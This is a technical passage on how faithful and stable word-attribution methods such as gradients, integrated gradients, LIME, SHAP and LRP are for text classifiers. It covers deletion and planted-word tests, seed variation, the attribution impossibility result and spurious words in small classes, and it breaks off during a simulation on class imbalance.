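The 2023 study avoids retraining by masking tokens when the classifier is first fine-tuned. Half of each batch stays intact. For each text in the other half, the procedure picks a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, this didn't reduce performance on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as long.

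The researchers also checked whether the masked texts were still unusual inputs for the network by comparing its internal values on them with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the specially trained classifiers passed consistently, and passing doesn't rule out that the texts were unusual in ways the check missed.

The deletion test then runs on the classifier itself, again with rescoring after each step. The numbers below are how many percentage points performance on SST-2 fell below that for random masking, averaged over all masking rates. The unsigned versions rank words by the absolute value of their scores.

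| Method | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 12.2 | – |
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Beam search | – | 56.4 |

Keeping the signs helps because removing words in order of their signed scores takes away the evidence for one class and leaves the evidence for the other, which can flip a two-class classifier's prediction. Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether comparing signed with unsigned scores is fair. For gradient × input, though, keeping the signs made the ranking worse than random, so its signs were misleading on this transformer.

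Leave-one-out and beam search score highest partly because of how they are defined. Leave-one-out masks one word at a time, as the test does, and beam search looks directly for the masking order that harms the prediction most. Their lead over integrated gradients is therefore better evidence of how well a ranking can do on this test than of a flaw in gradients.

The results also apply only to classifiers trained in this way, which limits their use for understanding existing models. But anyone about to fine-tune an encoder can easily adopt the procedure and get a classifier for which masking is meaningful.

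### Keeping the same amount of text

Other tests hide words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in the text 80% of the time. These tests use the size of the scores as well as their order, but they reward methods that give every word a high score. In January 2026, Huang and Chan measured this effect on IMDB reviews with a Llama model in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while existing gradient-based methods kept about 20. In the sufficiency test, which checks how well the kept words preserve the output, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients got 0.089.

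Huang and Chan remove this advantage by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. Keeping 30% of the text requires an α of 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, which makes their scores identical.

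With this correction, random scores no longer ranked first in the sufficiency test. Averaged over five datasets with Llama, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.500 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and no method was clearly the best. The comprehensiveness test removes the high-scoring words instead of keeping them. On this test, a new method by Huang and Chan had the best average on both Llama and Mistral, but random scores beat every real method on SST-2 with Mistral.

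On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needed that much context or the methods ordered the top words badly. In either case, someone who reads only the top five words may be misled. In the retraining study, by contrast, the first words removed had the largest effect, but its classifiers were fine-tuned for their task, whereas Llama was following a prompt. The correction also doesn't make the altered inputs less strange to the model, because the test still replaces word vectors with zeros.

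### Planted words

To avoid removing words, Bastings and colleagues inserted two invented marker words, #0 and #1, into copies of real texts in the training data and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, a single marker determines the label. In another, the marker does so only if a third invented word is also present. In the last, the order of the two markers determines the label.

Two checks made sure that a classifier trained on the mixture of real and altered texts relied on the markers. It had to get nearly 100% accuracy on altered test texts, and a classifier trained only on the real texts had to perform at chance on them. A faithful method should therefore rank the markers at the top for the first classifier.

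The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the planted rule. It is based on the top word for single markers and the top two words for the other rules. The ranges cover short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
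| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | – | – | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

Gradient saliency was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two words. Gradient × input never missed a single marker on the LSTM but usually missed it on BERT. Gradient saliency also did better than gradient × input on BERT in the subject–verb test described earlier, which is quite different from this one.

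A ranking can be even worse than its low precision indicates. On long film reviews with the two-word rule, a reader using the LSTM's gradient × input scores would have had to check 212 words on average to find both planted words.

Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's signed slopes instead of taking their norm reduced the precision of gradient saliency to between 0.38 and 0.45. For single markers in Wikipedia comments, tracing from the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients with a mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.28 or less. Two studies that report results for "gradients" may therefore reach opposite conclusions because they calculated different things.

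Planted words provide a clear but narrow test because they determine the label on their own, whereas ordinary evidence is spread over many words that partly repeat one another. In their retraining study, Madsen and colleagues object that a classifier may behave very differently on texts with a planted rule than on texts without one. High precision in finding planted words is good evidence that a method can expose a simple shortcut in the same architecture, but much weaker evidence that it correctly ranks "orbit", "shuttle" and "moon". Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

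### Documents assembled from different classes

TextFocus uses real sentences instead of invented words. It joins two or four texts in random order, half from the target class and half from other classes, and uses only texts that the classifier classifies correctly when given each one alone. In a mixture of positive and negative reviews, evidence for a positive prediction should come from the positive reviews, and evidence against it from the negative ones.

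The score is the share of all attribution, counted by absolute size, that falls on the correct side:

TextFocus = (positive scores in target texts + negative scores in other texts) / (all scores)

Each text's scores are first divided by its length. Suppose the target texts have positive scores adding up to 3 and negative scores adding up to −0.5, while the other texts have 1 and −2.5. Positive scores in the target texts and negative scores in the others count as correct. Ignoring signs, they make up 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 of the total of 7, so the overall score is 0.79. Random scores give about 0.5, and so did integrated gradients on an untrained network.

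Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers. Integrated gradients scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDB and 0.943 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845 on the same datasets. The other four methods, including gradient × input and DeepLIFT, scored close to 0.5 on all three. One of these four was the plain gradient, but the version tested averages signed slopes and had also failed to find the planted words, so its poor result isn't evidence against using the gradient's norm.

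TextFocus measures whether a method assigns its scores to the right text, but not whether it picks out the right words within that text. A method that assigned the whole score for a positive review to "the" would get a perfect result. This may explain why integrated gradients did so well on TextFocus but only moderately well at finding planted words in BERT. A good TextFocus result is evidence that the word scores have the right signs and fall in roughly the right place, but not that they rank the words within a sentence correctly.

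The expected answer can also be wrong, since a favourable review may contain a critical passage. Assembled documents are also unusual input for a classifier trained on single texts. Mariotti and colleagues found that swapping the sentences made no significant difference, and that words within a sentence kept a similar ranking when they repeated the sentence at several positions. This shows that the scores are stable within such documents, but not that the classifier processes them like normal ones.

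### Comparing each ranking with random words

A drop in probability is hard to judge without knowing how much an arbitrary set of words would have done. In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made this comparison for individual texts. Their test keeps the top 20% of the words and measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with kept words − score of empty text) / (score of full text − score of empty text)

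In one example, a model gives a film review a positive score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50. Retention is the share of the full review's gain over the empty text that remains, here 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The test then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of words. The win rate is the percentage of random sets with lower retention than the top-ranked words, so chance is 50%.

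Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to attention weights and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English classification tasks. When they kept only the highest-ranked words, the win rate against random sets was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In several film reviews, the gradient method ranked "a" highest and left out every adjective, and its selection lost to all of the random sets.

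The paper calls a win rate below 50% "anti-faithful", but most of the 18 such rates were only slightly below 50%, and just two were under 40%. A rate of 49% is better described as no different from chance. The lowest, 29.5%, was for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, a version of the inference task for which people marked the decisive words. GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of those examples right, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. Changing the prompt moved the gradient's win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%. It isn't clear what a faithful ranking would look like for a model that is mostly guessing.

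The results also depended on how the test removed the other words. Besides deleting them, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that would give away a label. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
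| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was nearly the same with deletion (83.7%) as with replacement (83.4%). Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients under one procedure and far worse under the other. Such large gaps were rare, and the median gap on the three tasks with short texts was 1.7 points. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both procedures and trusting a result more when they agree. That is sensible because deletion leaves unnatural fragments and replacement may add evidence for another class.

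They also tested BERT on IMDB, where the top words by gradient had an average retention of 0.519, compared with 0.182 for LIME and 0.149 for integrated gradients. In TextFocus, LIME and integrated gradients were far ahead on the same dataset with DistilBERT. So the highest-scoring method depends on the test as well as on the model and the task.

For LIME and integrated gradients, the highest-ranked words showed no statistically significant advantage over random words in any of the 500 IMDB reviews. This is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because with 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. Under the correction the paper describes for testing many texts at once, at least 50 of the 500 reviews must reach that value for any to count as significant.

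### Do faithful rankings match human judgement?

Basu and Chakraborty used the e-SNLI annotations to compare faithfulness with plausibility directly. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, they measured how much each text's top-ranked words overlapped with the words that people had marked, then correlated this overlap with the win rates. All six correlations, one for each pairing of model and method, were between −0.02 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

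In that experiment, a ranking that matched human judgement was no more likely to be faithful than one that didn't. This is a good reason not to choose a method just because its highlights look right. But the experiment covered a single dataset, and GPT-2 performed at chance on it. Noise in either measure would also push the correlations towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated in every classifier.

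### From average results to a single ranking

Most of these results are averages over hundreds of texts, but a user usually has one ranking and wants to know whether to believe it. A method with a precision of 0.99 on planted words in BERT can still be wrong about "eastwood" in a particular review, where the evidence is less clear-cut and there is no marker to check the ranking against.

The comparison with random words can be run on a single text, but a high win rate doesn't show that every word on the list matters. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence completely determines the prediction, and the top four words are that word and three irrelevant ones. A random set of four contains the decisive word 20% of the time, so the list wins the other 80% even though three of its four words are irrelevant. Changing the order of the four words within the list wouldn't affect the win rate either.

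A deletion curve depends on the order in which words are deleted. If deleting the top-ranked word sharply weakens the prediction and random deletions have little effect, that word probably mattered, provided the classifier can handle missing words. The curve is weaker evidence about lower-ranked words, because each is deleted from a text that has already lost all the words ranked above it. A flat curve doesn't show that the top word was unimportant, since another word may have taken over its role.

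When a prediction seems to depend on one surprising word, testing that word directly is more informative. If "henry" is at the top of the list for space, we can delete it, mask it or replace it with several other names, and run the classifier on each version. A consistent drop in the space logit relative to the other classes would show that the classifier relied on the name in that post, regardless of which attribution method ranked it highly.

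## Would the same model, trained again, name the same words?

Suppose that deleting "henry" from a post lowers the space logit, so the classifier relies on the name. Another classifier with the same architecture and training posts could be just as accurate but rely on different words, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the starting values of new weights and the order of the training posts. It usually also controls dropout, which switches off random units during training.

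### When several words carry the same evidence

Imagine that "Cape" and "Canaveral" occur in the training posts only as "Cape Canaveral". A linear classifier then always adds their two weights together, so the training data can determine only the sum. If the best sum for the space class is 4, these three classifiers fit the data equally well:

| Classifier | Weight of "Cape" | Weight of "Canaveral" | Effect of "Cape Canaveral" | Effect of "Cape Town" |
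|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In a post that mentions Cape Canaveral once, each word's score equals its weight, so "Cape" ranks above "Canaveral" in classifier A and below it in classifier C. Each ranking is correct for its own classifier. The difference between the classifiers shows up when a post mentions Cape Town, where "Cape" appears without "Canaveral".

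The training procedure determines how the weight is split. Plain gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, because the two words have the same value in every post, so the gap between the weights stays at its random starting value. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, they end at 2.1 and 1.9, and swapping the starting values reverses the ranking. A penalty on squared weights closes the gap, since 2² + 2² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. A penalty on absolute weights is 4 for every split in the table, so it favors none of them. In a network with hidden layers, how fast a weight changes also depends on the weights in later layers, so a small initial gap can grow.

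Many words can stand in for each other, like "superb" and "loved" in a favourable review, even though few always occur together. Retrained classifiers can weight such words differently with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Retraining only the top layers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers added on top of a pre-trained encoder. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, and the four datasets were financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies labelled with 28 occupations. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and the researchers compared word scores only on those texts.

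To compare two rankings, the researchers took the top 25% of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, both twins labeled one sentence from a film review as positive. One twin's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense". The two sets contained ten different tokens and shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%. Two random rankings of a long text would overlap by about 14%.

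The table shows the average overlap across all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. SHAP estimates the average effect on the output of adding a token to different subsets of the other tokens.

| Method | Two trained twins | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 56% means the twins shared about 72% of their top tokens. More surprisingly, gradient saliency agreed as well between a trained and an untrained classifier as between twins.

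However, "untrained" refers only to the top layers, which the researchers gave random weights. They kept the encoder, which had been pre-trained on large amounts of text. The result therefore shows that gradient saliency hardly depends on the layers that turn the encoder's output into class scores, not that it ignores the network. A faithful ranking should keep whatever the lower layers determine, as Binder and colleagues argued about images. The twins also shared most of their weights, since fine-tuning changed at most the last two encoder layers. Twins with separately pre-trained encoders might agree less.

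For integrated gradients and gradient saliency, the researchers combined each token's values by taking their norm, which discards the sign. SHAP's scores kept their signs, which could also partly explain why they changed so much more when the top layers were random.

The researchers also ran a deletion test on the untrained classifiers, replacing tokens in order of their scores until the predicted label changed. For BERT on SST-2, they had to replace 26% of the tokens with SHAP, 42% with gradient saliency and 49% in random order. The methods also beat random order in most, but not all, of the other combinations.

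This result is better read as a warning about deletion tests than as a failure of the methods, which is how Zafar and colleagues read it. A classifier with random top layers still computes its output from the words, so a faithful method should be able to find the words that affect it. Beating random order in a deletion test therefore doesn't show that the highlighted words reflect anything the classifier learned from the labels. The researchers recommend running the same test on an untrained classifier, which shows how much of the advantage over random order comes from something other than that learning.

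If redundant words cause much of the disagreement between twins, scoring whole sentences should reduce it, because it no longer matters which word in a sentence gets the credit. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested this with SHAP in *More Than Words*. Sentence rankings agreed better than token rankings in the 8 of 12 combinations that used film reviews or medical abstracts, but less well in the four that used Wikipedia articles. Perfect agreement is also more likely by chance when there are fewer items to rank. The top 25% of a four-sentence text is one sentence, and two random rankings would pick the same one a quarter of the time.

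### Changing only the seed

In an earlier study, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional networks and LSTMs without a pre-trained encoder, using ten seeds each. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They measured importance mainly by attention weights, but gradients and LIME showed similar patterns. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training made the rankings more consistent. That alone doesn't make them more accurate, because a procedure that always favoured "Cape" over "Canaveral" would be consistent too.

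Word scores can differ even more between fine-tuned transformers. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa, with 200 random seeds to separate opinion articles from news. They selected 100 classifiers whose accuracies, between 95.4% and 96.6%, didn't differ significantly. For two short news texts, the LRP scores from different classifiers in this group had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.42.

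On another news text, classifiers from two of the seeds gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised political nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three classified the text correctly, but a reader would draw very different conclusions about how they reached the answer. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time because its training has a single solution, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

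Two texts can't show how common such low correlations are, so Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) varied the task in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned 200 classifiers per dataset, again changing only the seed, and kept those with equivalent accuracy. To measure stability, they correlated each classifier's LRP scores for a text with the average scores of the others.

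In their simplest task, every sentence had ten words, and the classes differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". Stability was almost perfect, since each class had one decisive word and no other word could replace it. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" became the only evidence for the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, since its sentences had no marker word for attribution to highlight.

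A classifier's scores correlate more strongly with the average across classifiers than with the scores of another single classifier. If the scores consist of a shared part plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to only about 0.5 between two individual classifiers.

On real texts, the rankings were more stable for classifiers that separated astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for those that separated opinion from news. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts also differed in length and language. Stability on one task is therefore a poor predictor of stability on another, or even for another class in the same task.

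### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some disagreement is unavoidable when features are correlated. Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model.
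- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, there must be one model that gives j the higher score and another that gives it to k. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Choose a model f with φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and a model f' with φ_k(f') > φ_j(f').
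2. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other. Suppose it puts j above k.
3. A stable ranking keeps this order for f'.
4. A ranking that is faithful to f' has to put k above j, which is a contradiction.

If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument works with f. In the Cape Canaveral example, a fixed order can't match both classifier A and classifier C.

The proof doesn't depend on the architecture or the attribution method, so it applies to gradients and LRP as well as SHAP. Caraker and colleagues argue separately that a type of model has the Rashomon property when the features are interchangeable in the data, training treats them alike, and chance decides which one gets more weight. They also estimate how unequal the scores become. For gradient-boosted trees, which correct one another's errors in sequence, the inequality grows with the correlation. Lasso, a linear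 method that penalises absolute weights, keeps one feature and drops the rest. In random forests, which average independently trained trees, the inequality disappears as the number of trees grows. For neural networks, their argument holds only if training makes one feature in each group dominant.

Words are rarely interchangeable in a text network. "Superb" and "loved" have different vectors and occur in different contexts, so the model might rank the same one higher whatever the seed. But the contradiction needs only two classifiers that rank two words in opposite orders, and the seed experiments make it very likely that such classifiers exist. The core of the theorem therefore carries over to text, but it doesn't predict how often two words will change order. The paper acknowledges that this core is a one-line observation once the models disagree.

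In the paper's own small test on a transformer, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. Of the neighbouring token pairs, 14.5% were unstable. "Not" and "bad" had a flip rate of 40%, which is the rate when just one of the five classifiers reverses the order, because 4 of the 10 possible pairs of classifiers then disagree. The paper presents this as suggestive evidence rather than proof that its results extend to transformers.

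A larger test used 20 Newsgroups and 50 sets of boosted trees with bag-of-words input. The top word was unstable in 60% of the documents, and the top three were unstable in 91%. Yet only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10%. The paper's flip rates normally refer to importance averaged over a dataset, so the overall list can be fairly stable even when the rankings for individual documents are unstable.

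The proposed solution is to give up completeness. Averaging the scores over many retrained models produces ties, or near-ties, between interchangeable features. For classifiers A and C, the average is 2 for each word. Averaging over 25 models reduced flips to below 1% on artificial data, but on a medical dataset the least stable pair still flipped 30% of the time. An average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not be faithful to any single classifier. For example, classifier A ignores "Canaveral", although the word's average score is 2.

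### Is a different ranking a wrong one?

A ranking is usually meant to explain one trained classifier, so a different ranking after retraining need not be an error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires identical scores for functionally equivalent networks, meaning those that give the same output for every possible input. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement by design, but retrained classifiers that agree on 88% to 98% of test labels are not functionally equivalent. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that a model can give an input and its altered version the same label through different internal calculations, so a change in the scores may correctly reflect a change in the model's reasoning.

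Differences in attribution can also reveal differences in behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied decision policies that a formal check had shown to behave identically in their original setting. The policies had different attributions, and they behaved differently when conditions changed. Classifiers A and C would also behave differently from each other if posts about Cape Town started to arrive.

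This defence works only if the change comes from the classifier and not from the attribution method. Gradients and LRP return the same scores each time for a fixed network, but SHAP's scores can vary because it relies on random samples. Caraker and colleagues measured both sources of variation on a medical dataset. When they repeated SHAP on one neural network, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 trained networks, so most of the variation there came from the networks. For text, one can delete the disputed word from the same document and run both classifiers. If the prediction weakens only in the classifier that ranked the word highly, the two use different evidence.

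The defence is sufficient for an audit of one deployed classifier. Someone who wants to know whether that classifier relies on names needs a word ranking that is faithful to it, and how versions trained with other seeds behave is irrelevant. Seed variation is also a reason to audit the exact model in use. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports that changing the seed of a toxic-comment classifier left its balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of unfairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. The audit therefore has to be repeated whenever the classifier is retrained.

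Explaining a decision to the person it affects is harder. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated legal judgment for which equally accurate models produce very different explanations. Each explanation might be faithful to its own model, but which one the person receives would depend partly on a random seed.

The defence fails when someone uses the ranking to draw conclusions about a class or language. In the French experiment, a reader would conclude from one seed that political nouns distinguish news from opinion, and from another that punctuation does. To support a claim about journalism, words must recur across many seeds, which is why Rönnqvist and colleagues retrained their classifier before compiling class keyword lists. Recurrence isn't enough, though, because all the classifiers learn from the same documents. If most training posts containing "henry" are about space, every seed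 may put the name near the top of the ranking.

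## Why do the rankings mislead most for classes with few training examples?

A name like "henry" can reach the top of the list for any class. It has to appear in many posts to do so in a class with hundreds of training posts, but two or three may be enough in a class with five.

Word rankings for rare classes can mislead for three reasons. First, the classifier may have learned a spurious word, in which case a ranking with that word at the top is faithful and the error is in the classifier. Second, the classifier may learn different words each time it is trained, so the ranking depends on the random seed. Third, the class may have too few documents to support a keyword list or to test whether the list is good. Deleting a suspicious word can confirm that the classifier relies on it, and retraining can reveal instability, but neither solves the shortage of documents.

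A class can have few training documents in absolute terms, such as 5 of 50, or only relative to other classes, such as 2,500 of 225,000. Chance matches between words and a class depend mainly on the absolute number of documents in the class.

### Chance matches in small classes

Suppose a vocabulary includes 2,000 words that have nothing to do with any class, and each occurs in 10% of all documents, independently of the others. In a class of five documents, the probability that a given word occurs in at least three is

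10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

so about 17 of the 2,000 words do. Such matches quickly disappear as the class grows:

| Documents in the class | Irrelevant words expected in at least 60% of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | practically none (about 10⁻¹⁴) |

Dropping words that occur in fewer than three documents helps with larger classes but offers little protection here. Suppose the class also has 20 genuine keywords, each occurring in 30% of its documents. With five documents, about 3 genuine keywords and 17 irrelevant words pass the cutoff. With 50 documents and a cutoff of 13, about 16 genuine keywords and 2 irrelevant words pass.

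The problem can be worse in real collections, because the documents in a small class are often not independent. For example, five posts from one discussion thread may share names, signatures and quoted passages unrelated to the topic.

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate the probability of a perfect match. They consider a feature that is present in half of all examples, whatever the class. It matches a class of n examples perfectly if it is present in all of them or absent from all of them, which has a probability of

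2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

With one training example, a match is certain. With five, the probability is 1 in 16, and with ten it is 1 in 512. Out of 2,000 such features, about 125 perfectly match a class with five examples, and about 4 perfectly match a class with ten.

A word that occurs in only 10% of documents is much more likely to be absent from all of a small class's training examples than present in all of them. In the earlier example, about 1,180 of the 2,000 irrelevant words occur in none of the five documents, compared with about 10 for a class of 50. A classifier can learn to treat a word that occurs only in other classes as evidence against the rare one. A new document from the rare class contains about 118 of these words on average, and each may slightly lower its score for that class. The ranking can then give many irrelevant words negative scores, which may all correctly reflect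 how the classifier used those words.

These calculations leave out what a classifier has learned before it is trained on the labels. A pre-trained encoder already represents "nurse" and "doctor" by similar vectors, so a few examples can be enough for the classifier to pick out the right vocabulary. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports that RoBERTa classifiers trained on five examples per class reached 74% to 88% accuracy on three collections of short requests to digital assistants and banks, with 64 to 150 classes each. So although five documents can rule out little by themselves, not every classifier will necessarily rely on chance matches.

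### What the other classes can rule out

Documents from other classes provide evidence against false cues. If the collection has 1,000 such documents, each of the 17 irrelevant words occurs in about 100 of them, so only about 3 in every 103 documents containing a given word belong to the rare class. A well-trained classifier would not predict the class from that word alone.

An irrelevant word can receive a positive weight if it happens to be six times as common in the rare class as elsewhere. Combinations of words are harder to rule out than single words. If three irrelevant words happen to occur together in two of the five documents from the rare class, but in only about one of the thousand other documents, the training data contain almost nothing to show that the combination is meaningless.

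For a class with n examples, Hackstein and Bender write the number of examples outside the class as nk, where k is the imbalance ratio. As k grows, the share of those outside examples that contain their irrelevant feature approaches one half, showing that the feature is useless. With n = 5 and k = 20, that share is typically within 5 percentage points of 50%. However, they expect diminishing returns from increasing k, because severe imbalance also makes training harder and directs it toward the features of the larger class.

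Their experiments use images. In one, they trained classifiers on medical images and made the source hospital a spurious cue: one hospital supplied 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority class. The minority class always had 100 examples. Adding majority examples at first improved the accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital, but this average fell when the majority class was 30 times as large as the minority class.

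Examples from other classes can't refute a cue that never occurs in them. Hackstein and Bender mention copyright tags on images, and text has many more such cues because most words in a large vocabulary are rare. One example is the name "nicho", which occurred only in space posts. If a name occurs in one of the five documents and nowhere else in the collection, every document that contains it belongs to the class, and even a million documents without the name provide no evidence against it.

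Small classes also make it harder for training to separate words. In the example, each of the five documents contains about 131 irrelevant words that occur in none of the other four. Within the class, those 131 words always occur together, so the classifier can learn which of them to weight only from documents in other classes. In a class of 50, each document has only about one such word. When words occur together like this, random starting values can decide their ranking, as the "Cape Canaveral" example showed.

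### Eight kinds of web text

The web-text study by Rönnqvist and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on keyword lists for small classes. Their method, SACX (Stable Attribution Class Explanation), repeats the integrated gradients scoring described earlier over 100 training runs. In each run, they shuffled 38,760 English web texts and fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on about two thirds of them. The output layer started from new random weights and had a separate sigmoid for each class, so one text could have several labels. They took the 20 highest-scoring words from each held-out text that the classifier correctly assigned to a class, and kept only words selected in more than 70% of the runs.

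The table shows each class's F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds. The last column lists some of the highest-ranked stable words.

| Class | Texts | Mean F1 | Standard deviation | Stable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 14,136 | 78% | 2 | bundesliga, afp, nba |
| Informational description | 7,460 | 66% | 1 | abstract, storyline, faqs |
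| Opinion | 6,290 | 55% | 5 | review, weblog, psalm |
| Interactive discussion | 2,623 | 76% | 3 | faq, question, answer |
| Informational persuasion | 2,246 | 44% | 6 | description, isbn, product |
| How-to | 1,066 | 54% | 6 | how, howto, diy |
| Lyrical | 512 | 82% | 9 | lyrics, poem, songs |
| Spoken | 470 | 26% | 23 | none |

Lyrical and Spoken have almost the same number of texts, but Lyrical had the highest F1 of all the classes and a clear word list, with "lyrics" selected in 97 of the 100 runs. No word for Spoken passed the filter. Rönnqvist and colleagues think the low and variable F1 for Spoken is probably due to the small sample, but the results for Lyrical show that a similar number of texts can be enough. How distinctive the vocabulary is probably matters too. Song texts contain words such as "tonight" and "heaven", and web pages that print them often include the word "lyrics",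 while an interview can be about any subject.

Length may also have played a part. The Spoken texts average about 2,000 tokens and the Lyrical ones about 480. Twenty words are a much smaller share of a long transcript than of a song, so a useful word has to outrank more words to be among the twenty.

Spoken may have no word list because of the classifiers more than the attribution method. SACX scores only correct predictions, so a run in which the classifier recognises no Spoken texts selects no words for that class. If this happens in more than 30 of the 100 runs, no word can pass the 70% filter, however consistent the scores are in the other runs. The F1 figures fit this explanation. For example, 40 runs with an F1 of zero and 60 with an F1 of 43% would have a mean of 26% and a standard deviation of 21 points. Tracing the class's output in Spoken texts that the classifier missed would provide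 more scores, but using the true label as the target risks label leakage.

The larger classes had unstable words too. For informational descriptions, nine of the ten words with the highest average scores came from a single run each, and the tenth, "colin", came from three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th. Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go down to rank 22,940, on average across the classes, to collect 100 stable words.

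Part of this happens because some words are rare, not because of retraining. A word that occurs in only one text can be selected only when that text is in the held-out third, which happens in about 33 of the 100 runs. A word needs to occur in at least four texts to be available in 70% of the runs on average, so the filter would remove the rarest words even if every classifier gave them the same score. But rarity doesn't explain why "lollies" was selected just once, since it was available in about 33 runs. In most of those runs, either the word's score was too low or the classifier misclassified the text.

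The filter removes words that depend on chance in a single run, but it keeps any spurious cue that occurs throughout the collection. "Lyricsmode", apparently the name of a lyrics site, passed the filter for Lyrical with 91 runs. "Monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday" passed it for Opinion with 97 or 98 runs each, perhaps because many opinion pieces came from blogs that print the day of the week.

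### Does imbalance make rankings less stable?

Caraker and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of relative class size. They generated data with ten numerical features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. They then trained 30 models at each level of imbalance and checked whether the models agreed on which feature ranked higher in each of the 20 within-group pairs.

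| Ratio of minority to majority class | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 |
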